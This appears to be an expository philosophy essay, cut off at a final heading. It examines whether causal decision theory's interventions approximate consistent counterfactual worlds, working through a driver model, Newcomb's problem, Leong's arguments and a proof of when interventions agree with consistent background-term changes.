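# Can causal decision theory's interventions be justified as approximations to consistent counterfactual worlds?

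## What is wrong with imagining a decision changed at the last moment?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should value an option by what it would bring about, keeping fixed everything outside her causal influence. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and 1980s in response to evidential decision theory (EDT), according to which an agent should value an option by what she should expect on learning that she has taken it. The same option is usually rational under both theories. Revising for an exam helps to cause a pass and is also evidence of one, so a student who wants to pass has reason to revise under either theory. The theories differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

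To apply CDT, an agent has to imagine doing things that she may not do. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, describes this as taking the universe as it will stand at the moment of the physical act, changing only that act, and running the laws of physics forward from there. But if earlier events settled what the agent would do, a world with those same events and a different act is inconsistent with its own past. Philosophers disagree about how serious this is and what could justify reasoning from such a world.

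### Two ways of weighting the outcomes

Write *a* for an option, *s* for a state the world might be in, *u(a, s)* for how good the agent finds the result of *a* in *s*, and *P* for her degrees of belief. On each theory the value of *a* is a weighted sum over the states:

EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

Only the weights differ. P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, P(s and a) divided by P(a), and it measures how strongly the agent should expect *s* if she learns that she has done *a*. P(s | do(a)) is the probability of *s* when something sets the act to *a* regardless of its usual causes, so that the act gives no evidence about those causes.

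An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the difference between conditioning on an act and intervening on it. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot tell which days those are. On such a day she has a 90% chance of eating a banana on her way to work and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days both chances are 10%. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine costs her 20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she does not. Under EDT, eating the banana therefore has a value of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain, at least according to EDT in its simplest form. But eating the banana does not cause the migraine. With the *do* weights, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 whether or not she eats it. Eating the banana then has a value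 of −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, and the difference is the 1 unit that the banana is worth to her.

The founders of CDT formulated it without the *do* operator. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act, and they weight the possible outcomes by the probabilities of those conditionals. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms instead averaged over hypotheses about what the agent cannot influence. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that the founding versions coincide when there is a definite fact about what each option would lead to, given some further assumptions about outcomes and chances. He also notes that versions built on interventions explicitly hold everything fixed except the choice and whatever it influences.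 The trouble starts with that stipulation, and an advantage of the interventionist version is that it states the stipulation openly.

### Deleting an equation

The *do* notation comes from structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value from its direct causes and a background term. The background term stands for everything the model leaves unexplained. Take a driver who comes to the same junction every morning:

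- Habit: H = U_H
- Turn: T = |H − U_T|
- Arrival: A = 20 + 10T + U_A

H is 1 if her habit is to turn right and 0 if it is to turn left. T is 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn. The background term U_T is 1 on a morning when something makes her go against her habit, and 0 otherwise. A is the journey time in minutes, and U_A is the delay from traffic. This morning U_H = 1, U_T = 0 and U_A = 5, so she turns right and arrives after 35 minutes.

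An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation and background term unchanged. To work out do(T = 0), we replace the equation for the turn with T = 0 and solve the resulting set of equations.

| | Habit (H) | Against habit? (U_T) | Turn (T) | Arrival (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Under do(T = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

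So a left turn would save her ten minutes. The traffic stays as it was, and so does her habit, because no equation makes the habit depend on the turn. A passenger who merely *learned* that she had turned left would instead conclude that she had a left-turning habit after all, or that something had made her break her usual one. Philosophers use the term "backtracking" for reasoning from a supposed change in an event to changes in its causes, and an intervention rules it out.

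The lower row gives the only solution to the altered equations, but it conflicts with the equation that the intervention removed. With H = 1 and U_T = 0, that equation yields T = 1, while the lower row has T = 0. The original model allows a left turn on a morning when H and U_T are both 0 or both 1, but not on a morning when the habit is to turn right and nothing disturbs it. Under CDT, the driver has to imagine a left turn on that second kind of morning.

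### The same past, the same laws and a different act

If determinism is true, the same conflict arises without any model, even though a defender might reply that equations are only a modeller's device and that breaking one is harmless. Determinism is the thesis that the laws and the state of the world at an early time together fix everything that happens later. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* uses Lewis's slightly stronger definition: laws are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them are either always exactly alike or never exactly alike in particular matters of fact. On this definition the present fixes the past as well as the future, but the forward direction is enough to produce the contradiction.

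Suppose that a second before the junction the driver's brain and surroundings are in a certain state, and that this state and the laws of nature entail a right turn. If we imagine that she turns left while the state and the laws stay the same, they still entail a right turn, so in the imagined world she both turns right and does not turn right. McNamara makes the general point that a world that matched ours perfectly in both its earlier facts and its laws could not include the supposed change.

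If she is to turn left, either the past or the laws must be different. Lewis chose to change the laws slightly by allowing a small miracle, a local event that lets the imagined history branch off from the real one. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) point out the consequence in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. The standard account of counterfactuals implies that, in a deterministic world, anyone who had acted differently would have done so under different laws. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden makes the general point that under determinism either the laws or the past counterfactually depend on what one does, even though nobody's act can cause either to be different. CDT requires the agent to hold fixed whatever her act does not cause, which includes both the past and the laws, so she cannot fully comply.

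Chris Leong, who writes on decision theory for the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem without physics, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose you defect, and we ask what would have happened had you cooperated. In CDT's counterfactual world, Leong writes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, you are the kind of person who defects right up to the decision, and then "you magically cooperate". He calls this a decision counterfactual, and holds that inconsistent models of this sort don't describe anything that could have happened.

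In a later post, *Decisions*, Leong traces the puzzle to how people ordinarily think about choice. They assume that several choices are open to them, and that the past and present are the same whichever they make. These assumptions conflict if each brain state at the point of decision is compatible with only one choice, because several open choices would then require several brain states, and the present contains only one. Leong rejects the assumption that several choices are open. He sets quantum mechanics aside because it would make the probabilities of events determinate instead of the events. This dismisses quantum mechanics a little too quickly, because if the driver's brain state left a real chance of either turn, a left turn would contradict nothing in her past. But the chance would have to lie in this decision, since random events elsewhere would not remove the contradiction. The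 problem also does not require universal determinism. It arises for any decision that earlier events have settled, and an agent can seldom be sure that hers is not one of them.

In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Kment argues that an agent should evaluate an option on the assumption that it is jointly possible with the facts her decision does not affect. If determinism is true and those facts include the whole past and the laws, this assumption is false of every option except the one she takes. She might still do well to make it, but that also needs an argument.

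### Broken equations, broken laws and options one will not take

The driver's problem differs from cases in which a world breaks a model's equations without breaking any law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models describes a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone could intervene on the flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The equation for the flame would then fail because the model left out kerosene, but no law of physics would be broken. A randomised drug trial is similar, since a coin flip determines who takes the drug, instead of the patient's education or health insurance. In both cases a real process overrides the usual causes, and a fuller model would include it. The deliberating driver has no such process to point to. She wants to know what would happen if *she* turned left, not if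 her passenger seized the wheel, which might have quite different results.

A world can also break the laws while satisfying every equation of a model. If we remove habit from the driver's model and write T = U_T, nothing else in the model explains the turn. A left turn then requires only a different value of U_T, which violates no equation. But if her brain state in fact determines the turn, a world with that same brain state and a left turn still breaks the laws.

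Whether an agent knows what she will choose is a separate question from whether her choice is determined. A driver who has turned right every day for ten years may be quite certain that she will do so again, although her brain leaves a tiny real chance of a left turn. Turning left is then consistent with her past and with the laws of nature. Another driver may have no idea which way she will go, even though her brain state has already settled it. Both turns seem open to her, but one of them is impossible given that state. Certainty about one's own choice does raise difficulties for decision theory, but they concern the agent's evidence and can arise even when nothing determines the act.

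Decision theorists often draw their models like the one with habit struck out. Salamon, in *Decision theory*, presents CDT as surgery on a graph in which the agent's action is a node with no arrows leading into it. A reader asked why these nodes had no parents, and was told in the discussion that one could add them but the decision procedure would basically ignore them. This is accurate about the procedure, which gives the same numbers whether the modeller draws the causes of the act and then cuts them off or never draws them. But the causes left out of the model still exist in the world. If habit drives the turn, the model without habit gives the same advice about the same impossible morning as the model that includes it, and a reader can no longer tell from the model that the morning is impossible.

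The smaller model would be the right one in one case, where Cheryl believes that her deliberation really does break the link between her potassium level and her breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that she should not then take the original graph to describe her. In the graph without the arrow for that link, EDT and CDT agree, and eating a banana is no longer bad news. Whether her belief is true depends on how people come to act, and a modeller cannot settle that by leaving out an arrow.

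### Newcomb's problem

Often the causes of a decision affect nothing else, and an agent can safely ignore them. The best-known case where they do affect something else is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. If it forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box; otherwise it left the box empty. She knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows.

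| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to CDT, an agent should take both boxes, because her choice cannot alter their contents and the two together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whether the opaque box is full or empty. According to EDT, she should take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. Suppose she is in fact going to take one box and considers, as CDT requires, what would happen if she took both. She imagines the million still in place. But the predictor put it there because of facts about her, and if those same facts also led her to take one box, she is imagining a world where they still hold and yet she takes both.

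Leong thinks CDT's imagined scenarios are inconsistent but often useful, because the inconsistency often doesn't affect the choice. The driver's case makes this plausible, since twenty-five minutes looks like the right answer to her question even though she got it by imagining a morning that her own habits exclude. But an answer can look right without anyone knowing why it is right or when it will stop being right. We still need an explanation of why advice drawn from a world that could not have existed should guide a choice in this one.

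## How could a consistent alternative justify the intervention?

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, posted in January 2019, Leong suggested that CDT's impossible worlds are useful because they approximate possible ones. The driver could not have turned left with an undisturbed right-turning habit, but she could have had a left-turning habit. If her habit affects the journey time only through the turn, the journey takes twenty-five minutes in both cases, so she can imagine the impossible case and still get the right journey time for the possible one.

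The possible left turn is part of a consistent alternative, a complete way things could have been that breaks none of the model's equations or laws. Leong calls consistent alternatives "raw counterfactuals" to distinguish them from the "decision counterfactuals" that CDT uses.

### The argument in steps

Leong makes his case in a few sentences. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

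1. Only a consistent model describes something that could have happened, and a person weighing an option wants to know what could have happened.
2. In an ordinary decision problem, for each option the agent will not take, there is a consistent alternative in which she was always going to take it and nothing else that matters is different.
3. Intervening on her act gives the same outcome as that alternative.
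4. So in an ordinary problem she can rely on the outcome she gets by intervening.

The wording of premise 2 follows a remark Leong made in September 2019. He wrote that pretending someone magically turns left at the last moment is not very different from assuming a slightly different universe, in which she was always going to turn left and the difference was never going to affect anything else.

The driver's model contains several consistent left turns. This table compares three of them with the intervention.

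| Left turn | Habit (H) | Against habit? (U_T) | Traffic delay (U_A) | Arrival (A) | Breaks an equation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By intervention | 1 | 0 | 5 | 25 | Yes |
| With a left-turning habit | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | No |
| Against a right-turning habit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 | No |
| With a left-turning habit, in heavy traffic | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | No |

The driver arrives after twenty-five minutes if she turns left out of habit or against a habit of turning right, just as she does under the intervention. But a left turn in heavy traffic is equally consistent, and then the trip takes fifty minutes. Consistency alone is therefore not enough to determine how long the trip would take if she turned left. She also needs the condition that nothing else that matters is different, which excludes the heavy traffic.

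*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives a formal method for building alternatives of this sort. Every equation stays in force, and any change in the act has to come from changes in the background terms. The new background terms should be close to the old ones but may differ enough to explain the changed act, so the act's causes can change along with its effects. The paper likens an intervention, by contrast, to a small miracle. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that a person who changes a background term is uncertain of its value and is asking what would happen if it were different, rather than intervening. It also observes that we can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by fixing a suitable set of variables. Leong's argument requires an intermediate position that lets the habit vary but holds the traffic fixed.

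He does not say how to decide what may vary. When he discusses replacing an agent's decision procedure with one that chooses differently, he writes that the two should be similar in certain ways, but he has not yet said which.

### Why not describe the consistent alternative directly?

Leong has a practical reason for asking about an inconsistent left turn, even if the driver wants to know about a consistent one. Tracing the change back through time takes a lot of work. We would have to say when and why the driver acquired a left-turning habit, then follow the consequences forward to this morning. She might have lived on another street, or had a colleague to collect on the way. In a textbook problem we can usually make up a history that fits the description and gives the same answer, but in real decisions we lack the data to do so. To evaluate the intervention, she needs to know only about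 the roads and the traffic.

This reason creates a difficulty for premise 2, because if we lack the data to build the consistent alternative, we may also be unable to tell whether it differs in anything else that matters. The driver can partly answer this. It is enough for her to know that none of the histories likely to have made her turn left would have changed the traffic or the roads. She can know that without identifying the right history or working any of them out in detail.

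According to Leong, the approximation breaks down when making the changed decision consistent with the past requires changing a part of the environment that matters to the problem. His example is Newcomb's problem, where a different decision requires a different past self and therefore a different prediction. He would give up the intervention there and build a new decision theory on consistent alternatives.

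The condition is unclear when consistent alternatives give different travel times. Suppose the driver goes against her habit only when the radio reports an accident that slows every road in the area. If we keep her habit, she turns left only on mornings of heavy traffic, but if we change it, we can find a left turn that takes twenty-five minutes. Premise 2 requires only that a suitable alternative exist, and the one with the changed habit is suitable. But someone who wanted the alternative closest to the actual morning might well choose the one with the accident, since adding a radio report is a smaller change than changing a habit of many years. That person would conclude that the intervention gives the wrong time.

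### What Leong changed in September 2019

In January, Leong had held that any other kind of counterfactual gets its meaning from consistent alternatives. By September 2019 he thought this went too far. He argued that since only one decision is ever really open, people construct counterfactuals, and we should not expect to find one objectively true definition of them. Several definitions might be worth having. He still found consistent alternatives especially useful, because a person who knows only part of how things are often wants to consider every state of the world that fits what she knows, and an inconsistent state cannot be one of them. He also still thought that most uses of CDT's counterfactuals are justified because they approximate consistent ones.

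He also allowed that we might have reasons to work with inconsistent descriptions directly, since we cannot always tell at once whether a description is consistent. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a description includes a live mouse and a cat that is both alive and dead, we can prove from it that the mouse is dead. But if we treat the description as a stored list, we can look up the entry for the mouse and find that it is alive. CDT similarly avoids deriving the contradiction, because we delete the equation for the turn before working out the journey time. Leong asked why anyone should care which of these inconsistent lists is best unless each stands in for a consistent situation. He suspected there might be another reason but could not yet explain it well.

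Abram Demski, who also works on the foundations of decision theory, commented that counterfactuals could be subjective and still constrained. Many Bayesians call probability subjective but still require a person's probabilities to cohere with one another. Demski leaned towards a similar view of counterfactuals, on which they must be consistent with evidential predictions, though he did not claim to be free of confusion about it. One basic version of the constraint is that if we suppose you did what you actually did, we should get what actually happened. Leong replied that he saw less disagreement between them than Demski did, since he too thought some definitions were more natural than others. He also asked what the basic constraint meant, because it seemed to him trivial on one reading and circular on another.

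The basic constraint seems close to trivial for the driver. Intervening to make her turn right gives thirty-five minutes, which is what actually happens, and so does a consistent alternative in which nothing changes. Neither result helps us evaluate a left turn. Requiring agreement with evidential predictions in general would be a far stronger constraint. Taken at face value, it would count against the intervention in Cheryl's case, where eating a banana is evidence of a migraine but doesn't cause it.

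### How good does the approximation have to be?

Leong's argument depends on the term "approximate", but he does not define it. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) usefully distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a target system, from an idealization, which is a separate system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. An impossible system cannot be an idealization, but we may still be able to get an approximation without such a system. For example, as a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, so zero is a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere. Zero is not the ratio for an infinitely large sphere, because no such sphere could exist. Its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and every point in space is a finite distance from the centre.

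The morning that the driver imagines under CDT is as impossible as the infinite sphere, but twenty-five minutes may still accurately describe a left turn on a consistent morning. A defender of CDT could instead appeal to the altered equations, since they are consistent taken by themselves and Norton lets mathematical objects serve as idealizations. In either case, the figure has to fit a morning that did not happen, so the driver cannot check it by timing the drive.

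Norton doubts that a single standard of admissible error applies everywhere, since an error of 10% may be acceptable in one context and serious in another. Leong writes that the consistent alternative should give the same answer as the intervention, but "answer" could mean what would happen or what to do. He does not distinguish the following standards, and the comparison between them goes beyond his proposal:

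- Same outcome: in every state the agent thinks possible, the intervention and the consistent alternative agree about everything she cares about.
- Nearly the same expected value: they may disagree about particular outcomes, but each option comes out with almost the same value on average.
- Same ranking: they put the options in the same order, whatever the values.

If the intervention and the consistent alternatives agree on outcomes, they also agree on expected values and on the ranking of options, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the driver calculates by intervening that a left turn takes twenty-five minutes, whereas the consistent alternatives would give twenty-two minutes on half of the mornings and twenty-eight on the rest. Her figure is three minutes off every morning, though it matches the average. Similarly, a method that overstated the value of every option by 1,000 would still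 rank the options correctly.

An agent who has to pick one option from a fixed list only needs to know which is best. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, apply a standard of this kind to a related problem. They ask when the best choice in a "small world", the statistician Leonard Savage's term for a simplified picture of a decision, is also part of the best choice in the full world. They prove that two conditions are together sufficient. The facts of nature that the agent considers must be probabilistically independent of those she overlooks. Her utility must also take the form *r* + *q* + *k·r·q*, where *r* is the utility of the consequences she considers, *q* is the utility of those she overlooks and *k* is a constant within certain limits. A homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance could then ignore many other facts about her life if they are unrelated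 to storms and her utility has this form. If the overlooked facts were correlated with storms, the result would no longer guarantee that her choice was best. The driver faces a similar risk if whatever made her a right-turner also affects the traffic.

### The half-gap condition

Values that are only nearly right can still identify the best option, provided that the errors are small compared with the differences between options. Write C(a) for the value of option *a* in the consistent alternative and U(a) for its value under the intervention. Suppose that U(a) and C(a) never differ by more than *e*. Let *a* be the option with the highest value of C, and let *g* be the gap between it and the second best. For any other option *b*,

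U(a) − U(b) ≥ (C(a) − e) − (C(b) + e) ≥ g − 2e

The right-hand side is positive when *e* is less than *g*/2. So the best option stays best if each value is wrong by less than half the gap between the best and the second best.

Take two options with true values of 50 and 40, which leaves a gap of 10.

| | Better option | Worse option | Which one looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 50 | 40 | The better one |
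| Errors of 3, in opposite directions | 47 | 43 | The better one |
| Errors of 6, in opposite directions | 44 | 46 | The worse one |
| Errors of 6, in the same direction | 56 | 46 | The better one |

Errors of 3 can never reverse the order, but errors of 6 reverse it if they understate the better option and overstate the worse one. Errors that all options share cancel out, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The same bound appears in research on reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards which actions to take. According to *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), errors in the scores can change the chosen action only where the gap is at most twice the size of the error.

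The driver sometimes needs only a weaker condition than this. Suppose she is thinking about a morning on which she will in fact turn right. Intervening to make her turn right changes nothing, so her value for a right turn is exact and only her value for a left turn can be wrong. An error smaller than the whole gap then leaves their order unchanged. She needs the half-gap condition when she does not know which way she will turn and averages over mornings of both kinds, because both values may then be wrong.

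A mistaken ranking also does less harm when the options are close. An agent whose values are wrong by at most *e* never loses more than 2*e* by following them, because an option worse than the best by more than 2*e* cannot be ranked first. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) applies this to programs that learn from noisy estimates. When the gap between options is large compared with the noise, the program will probably choose well, and when the gap is very small, a wrong choice loses little. The harm comes when the gap and the noise are of similar size. In the example above, the agent lost 10 units through errors of 6, but if the gap between the two options had been only 1, she could have lost no more than 1 through the same errors.

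An approximation may also be accurate enough for one decision but not for another that uses the same numbers. Suppose that turning left would really save the driver ten minutes, but her estimates for the two roads are each off by three minutes, in opposite directions, so the saving looks like four. She still correctly turns left. Now suppose that the left-hand road has a toll, and that she would give up eight minutes to avoid paying it. Turning left is now better by only two minutes, and the same errors make it look four minutes worse, so she makes the wrong choice.

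### Correct, or only harmless?

Even if the approximation is good enough, it does not follow that intervening is the correct way to value an option. On Leong's account, CDT's interventions have the same status as a rule of thumb, such as doubling a Celsius temperature and adding 30 to estimate Fahrenheit. At 10 degrees the rule gives exactly the right result, 50, and at 20 degrees it gives 70 instead of 68, but at 100 degrees it gives 230 instead of 212. We trust the rule for everyday temperatures because it stays close to the exact formula there, and we go by the formula where they diverge.

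Some philosophers defend idealized models in science along similar lines. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes Michael Strevens, who holds that such models distort only details that do not matter to what the scientist wants to explain. If he is right, the distortions are harmless, though the models are still inaccurate. This defence would excuse CDT's false assumption that the driver's turn can vary independently of her habit, so long as the distortion affects nothing she cares about.

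This justification gives a causal decision theorist less than she wants. She takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because she thinks the intervention gives the right values there too, and its agreement with consistent alternatives in other cases can't justify it where the two disagree. She might also reverse the argument and say that consistent alternatives are useful because they usually match interventions. Agreement in ordinary cases doesn't settle which method is the standard and which is the approximation. To resist this, Leong needs his premise that only consistent models describe what could have been, and by September he no longer treated consistent alternatives as the source of every other counterfactual's meaning.

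The premise is open to challenge. An alternative can be possible without being relevant to a decision. A driver could have turned left in heavy traffic, but that possibility does not help them decide whether to turn left this morning. In the discussion below *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong conceded to Demski that he would still have to justify caring about raw counterfactuals, though he expected this to be much easier than justifying an interest in inconsistent situations. A follower of David Lewis would object for a different reason. A world with a small miracle violates our laws of nature but is consistent, and someone who thinks the laws could have been slightly different will count it as a way things could have gone.

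The clause that nothing else that matters is different may also make the argument circular. The driver uses this clause to keep the traffic delay at five minutes. If her reason is that her turn does not cause the traffic, she is applying CDT's own rule about what to hold fixed. She has then chosen the consistent alternative to match the intervention, so their agreement is no evidence for either. The agreement would be some evidence if she had independent grounds to think that the traffic would have been the same in most of the histories that end in a left turn. Agreement is also weak evidence if the model leaves out her habit, because such a model allows a consistent left turn whether or not her brain and her past would allow one.

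Leong later identified a more general circularity. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he asks why an agent should not adopt an absurd set of possible worlds, containing only the actual world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We could reply that she would make poor decisions, but judging her decisions means imagining how she would fare in various worlds, which requires a prior view about which worlds are possible. An agent who builds a decision theory on some set of worlds will generally conclude that agents who start from the same set decide best. Leong accepts the circularity because otherwise we may reach a point where we can offer no justification at all.

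However, a causal decision theorist could accept a circular justification of her own, one that starts and ends with interventions. The driver does not have to settle that dispute before she reaches the junction if both methods lead to the same turn. But she has to know that they do without first working out the consistent alternative, because the intervention was meant to save her that work.

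## When does an intervention agree exactly with a consistent change?

To check for agreement, the driver can look in her model for a background term that directly affects only her turn and could have produced a left turn with her habit as it was. If there is one, changing it alone, with every equation in force, gives the same journey time as intervening, and the same value for every other variable in the model.

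### A proof in causal order

Take a structural causal model whose arrows never form a loop. We can list its variables so that each equation refers only to variables earlier in the list and to background terms. Let D be the decision and U_D its background term. In fact D = d, and we want to know about another option, d′. The result needs two conditions:

- U_D enters no equation except the one for D.
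- U_D has some value u′ which, together with the actual values of D's direct causes, makes that equation yield d′.

An intervention replaces D's equation with D = d′ and leaves all the background terms unchanged. The consistent change keeps all the equations and changes U_D to u′.

1. Variables before D keep their actual values in both cases, because neither procedure touches their equations or their background terms.
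2. D is d′ under the intervention by stipulation. Under the consistent change, D's direct causes come earlier in the list and so have their actual values, and with those values and u′ the equation yields d′.
3. The first variable after D has the same equation in both cases. U_D is not among its background terms, and the variables it depends on already agree, so it takes the same value. The same reasoning applies to the next variable, and so on to the end of the list.

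*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) states that, in models of this kind, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. This property allows a shorter proof. If U_D is u′, the agent chooses d′ anyway, so intervening to make her choose d′ changes nothing. But that intervention deletes the only equation in which U_D appears, so its result is the same whether U_D is u′ or has its actual value. The consistent world therefore matches the result of intervening in the actual one.

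For the driver, the consistent change is that she turns left despite her habit of turning right, with U_T equal to 1 instead of 0. That morning differs from the one she imagines under CDT only in U_T, which stands for whatever made her go against her habit.

If both conditions hold in every state that an agent thinks possible, the agreement carries over to expected values. Write *u* for a complete setting of the background terms, W(u) for the payoff it leads to, and uₐ for the same setting with the decision's own term changed, where necessary, so that she does *a*. CDT's value for *a* is then

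U(a) = Σᵤ P(u) · W(uₐ)

Every world in this sum obeys every equation. The agreement also meets the strictest standard for an approximation, because the outcome is the same in every state.

Two published papers come close to this result. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* gives a numerical example with the equations X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms must be 1, 1 and −1, and we ask what would have happened had Y been 3. Intervening on Y gives Z = 3, and so does raising U_Y from 1 to 2. The paper points out the match but does not generalise it. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that some setting of the background terms always reproduces the intervention, provided that each combination of values comes from exactly one setting. But the theorem does not establish that only the decision's own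 term has to change, and it excludes models in which some variable has no background term. Neither paper states the result in the form above, so the proof is best treated as an original but elementary derivation from the standard definitions.

### When no value of the term yields the other choice

A well-known example of Judea Pearl's shows what happens without the second condition. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Each rifleman fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill. Under an intervention that stops rifleman A from firing, rifleman B still fires and the prisoner dies. But rifleman A's equation has no background term, so the only consistent world in which he doesn't fire is one where the court gave no order and the prisoner lives. If he wanted to save the prisoner and reasoned from that world, he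 would lower his rifle, which looks useless once the captain has signalled.

In some models, no consistent world contains the other choice. If the order had to be given, rifleman A fires in every world that obeys the equations. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) lists this as a general limitation of keeping the equations intact, since a counterfactual question may then have no defined answer.

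A background term may also exist but be too weak. Suppose an impulse can make the driver turn right when her habit is to turn left, but nothing can make her turn left when her habit is to turn right, so that T = max(H, U_T). When H = 0, U_T determines the turn, but when H = 1, she turns right whatever the value of U_T. On a morning when H = 1, a consistent left turn therefore requires a different habit. The drive still takes twenty-five minutes, so the two methods can agree without the second condition, but the proof no longer guarantees that they will.

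We can formally repair any such model by adding a background variable. An appendix to *Backtracking Counterfactuals* does this with a variable that either leaves the decision to its usual equation or overrides that equation with a chosen value. An intervention is then a change in this variable, and every equation still holds. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016) similarly defines an intervention on a variable as a cause that the model leaves out, that can set the variable to any value, and that is independent of the variable's other causes. Agreement is then almost automatic, because we have supplied a variable with the properties that the proof requires.

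But adding a term to a model does not show that anything in the world corresponds to it. In the firing squad case, the term could correspond to a jammed rifle, if we only want to know whether the prisoner would have died. In the driver's case, a passenger seizing the wheel would satisfy the new equation, but the driver needs something in her own deliberation that could have gone differently and that affects only the turn.

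### When the term affects something else

Take again the driver who goes against her habit only when the radio reports an accident, and let the accident add fifteen minutes to the journey by either road. U_T now stands for the accident, and it enters the equation for her journey time:

A = 20 + 10T + 15U_T + U_A

With five minutes of ordinary traffic, intervening to make her turn left still gives twenty-five minutes. Changing U_T gives forty minutes, because the accident that makes her turn left also slows her down.

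The error has an exact form. Write W(d, u) for the payoff when the decision is *d* and its background term is *u*, with all the other background terms at their actual values. If changing the term from *u* to *u′* changes the decision from *d* to *d′*, the total change in payoff is

W(d′, u′) − W(d, u) = [W(d′, u) − W(d, u)] + [W(d′, u′) − W(d′, u)]

An intervention gives the left-hand bracket. The right-hand bracket is the error, the part of the change that reaches the payoff through other variables while the decision stays at *d′*. For the driver, the brackets are −10 and +15 minutes. She expects to save ten minutes by turning left, but in the consistent alternative she loses five. If the accident added only three minutes, the error would satisfy the half-gap condition, and turning left would still be faster.

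A shared term does not always cause an error, because the right-hand bracket keeps the decision at *d′*. If the accident delayed traffic only on the right-hand road, the driver would avoid the delay by turning left. Both methods would then give a journey time of twenty-five minutes, even though U_T still entered two equations.

Economists have met the same problem. LeRoy (2024), in *Reconsidering Causation*, criticises the common practice of studying a variable's effects by deleting the equation that determines it. One of LeRoy's examples is the model

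y₁ = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

y₂ = a·y₁ + c·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ come from outside the model. If a change in x₁ raises y₁ by one unit, y₂ rises by *a*. If a change in x₂ does so, y₂ rises by *a* + *c*/b₂, because x₂ also affects y₂ directly. Deleting the equation for y₁ gives the answer *a* and leaves out the *c*/b₂.

LeRoy finds the deletion harmless when everything that determines the cause reaches the effect only through the cause. *Implementation-Neutral Causation* (LeRoy 2015) calls causation "implementation neutral" when every outside change that produces a given change in the cause also produces the same change in the effect. In the driver's original model, her habit and U_T both reach the journey time only through the turn, so a left turn took twenty-five minutes whether she changed her habit or went against it. LeRoy's analysis covers linear models, but the shorter proof above extends the point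 to any acyclic model. If every background term we change reaches the payoff only through the decision, the payoff is the same as under the intervention, although other variables, such as her habit, may differ.

A modeller might try to remove a shared background term, which has too many effects, by splitting it. Sjölander assumes that background terms are independent and recommends adding any common cause to the model as a variable. If we add the accident, it gets its own equation, and the driver's turn depends on her habit and the accident. But we assumed that only an accident makes her go against her habit, so her turn no longer has a background term. Splitting helps only if something else, such as a whim, could also have made her turn left.

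### The same worlds with different causes

To find the right consistent world, we have to know which term belongs to the decision alone. An example from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* shows that a list of consistent worlds does not contain this information. Let X be a decision, Y something the agent cares about, and U the only background term, which is 0 or 1. The table compares three models on an occasion when U = 0, and gives the value Y would have in each if X were 1.

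| Equations | Does X have a term of its own? | Y when we intervene | Y in the consistent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = U, Y = X | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Y = U, X = Y | No, X has no term | 0 | 1 |
| X = U, Y = U | No, X shares its term with Y | 0 | 1 |

All three models allow the same two worlds, one where X and Y are both 0 and one where they are both 1. The paper proves more generally that if two models have the same solutions for every setting of the background terms, reasoning with intact equations gives the same results in both. But an intervention on X changes Y only in the model where X causes Y.

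This limits how far Leong's argument supports CDT. A consistent alternative may justify an intervention, but finding that alternative requires first knowing what causes what, so an agent cannot derive CDT's advice from consistency alone.

### The smoking lesion

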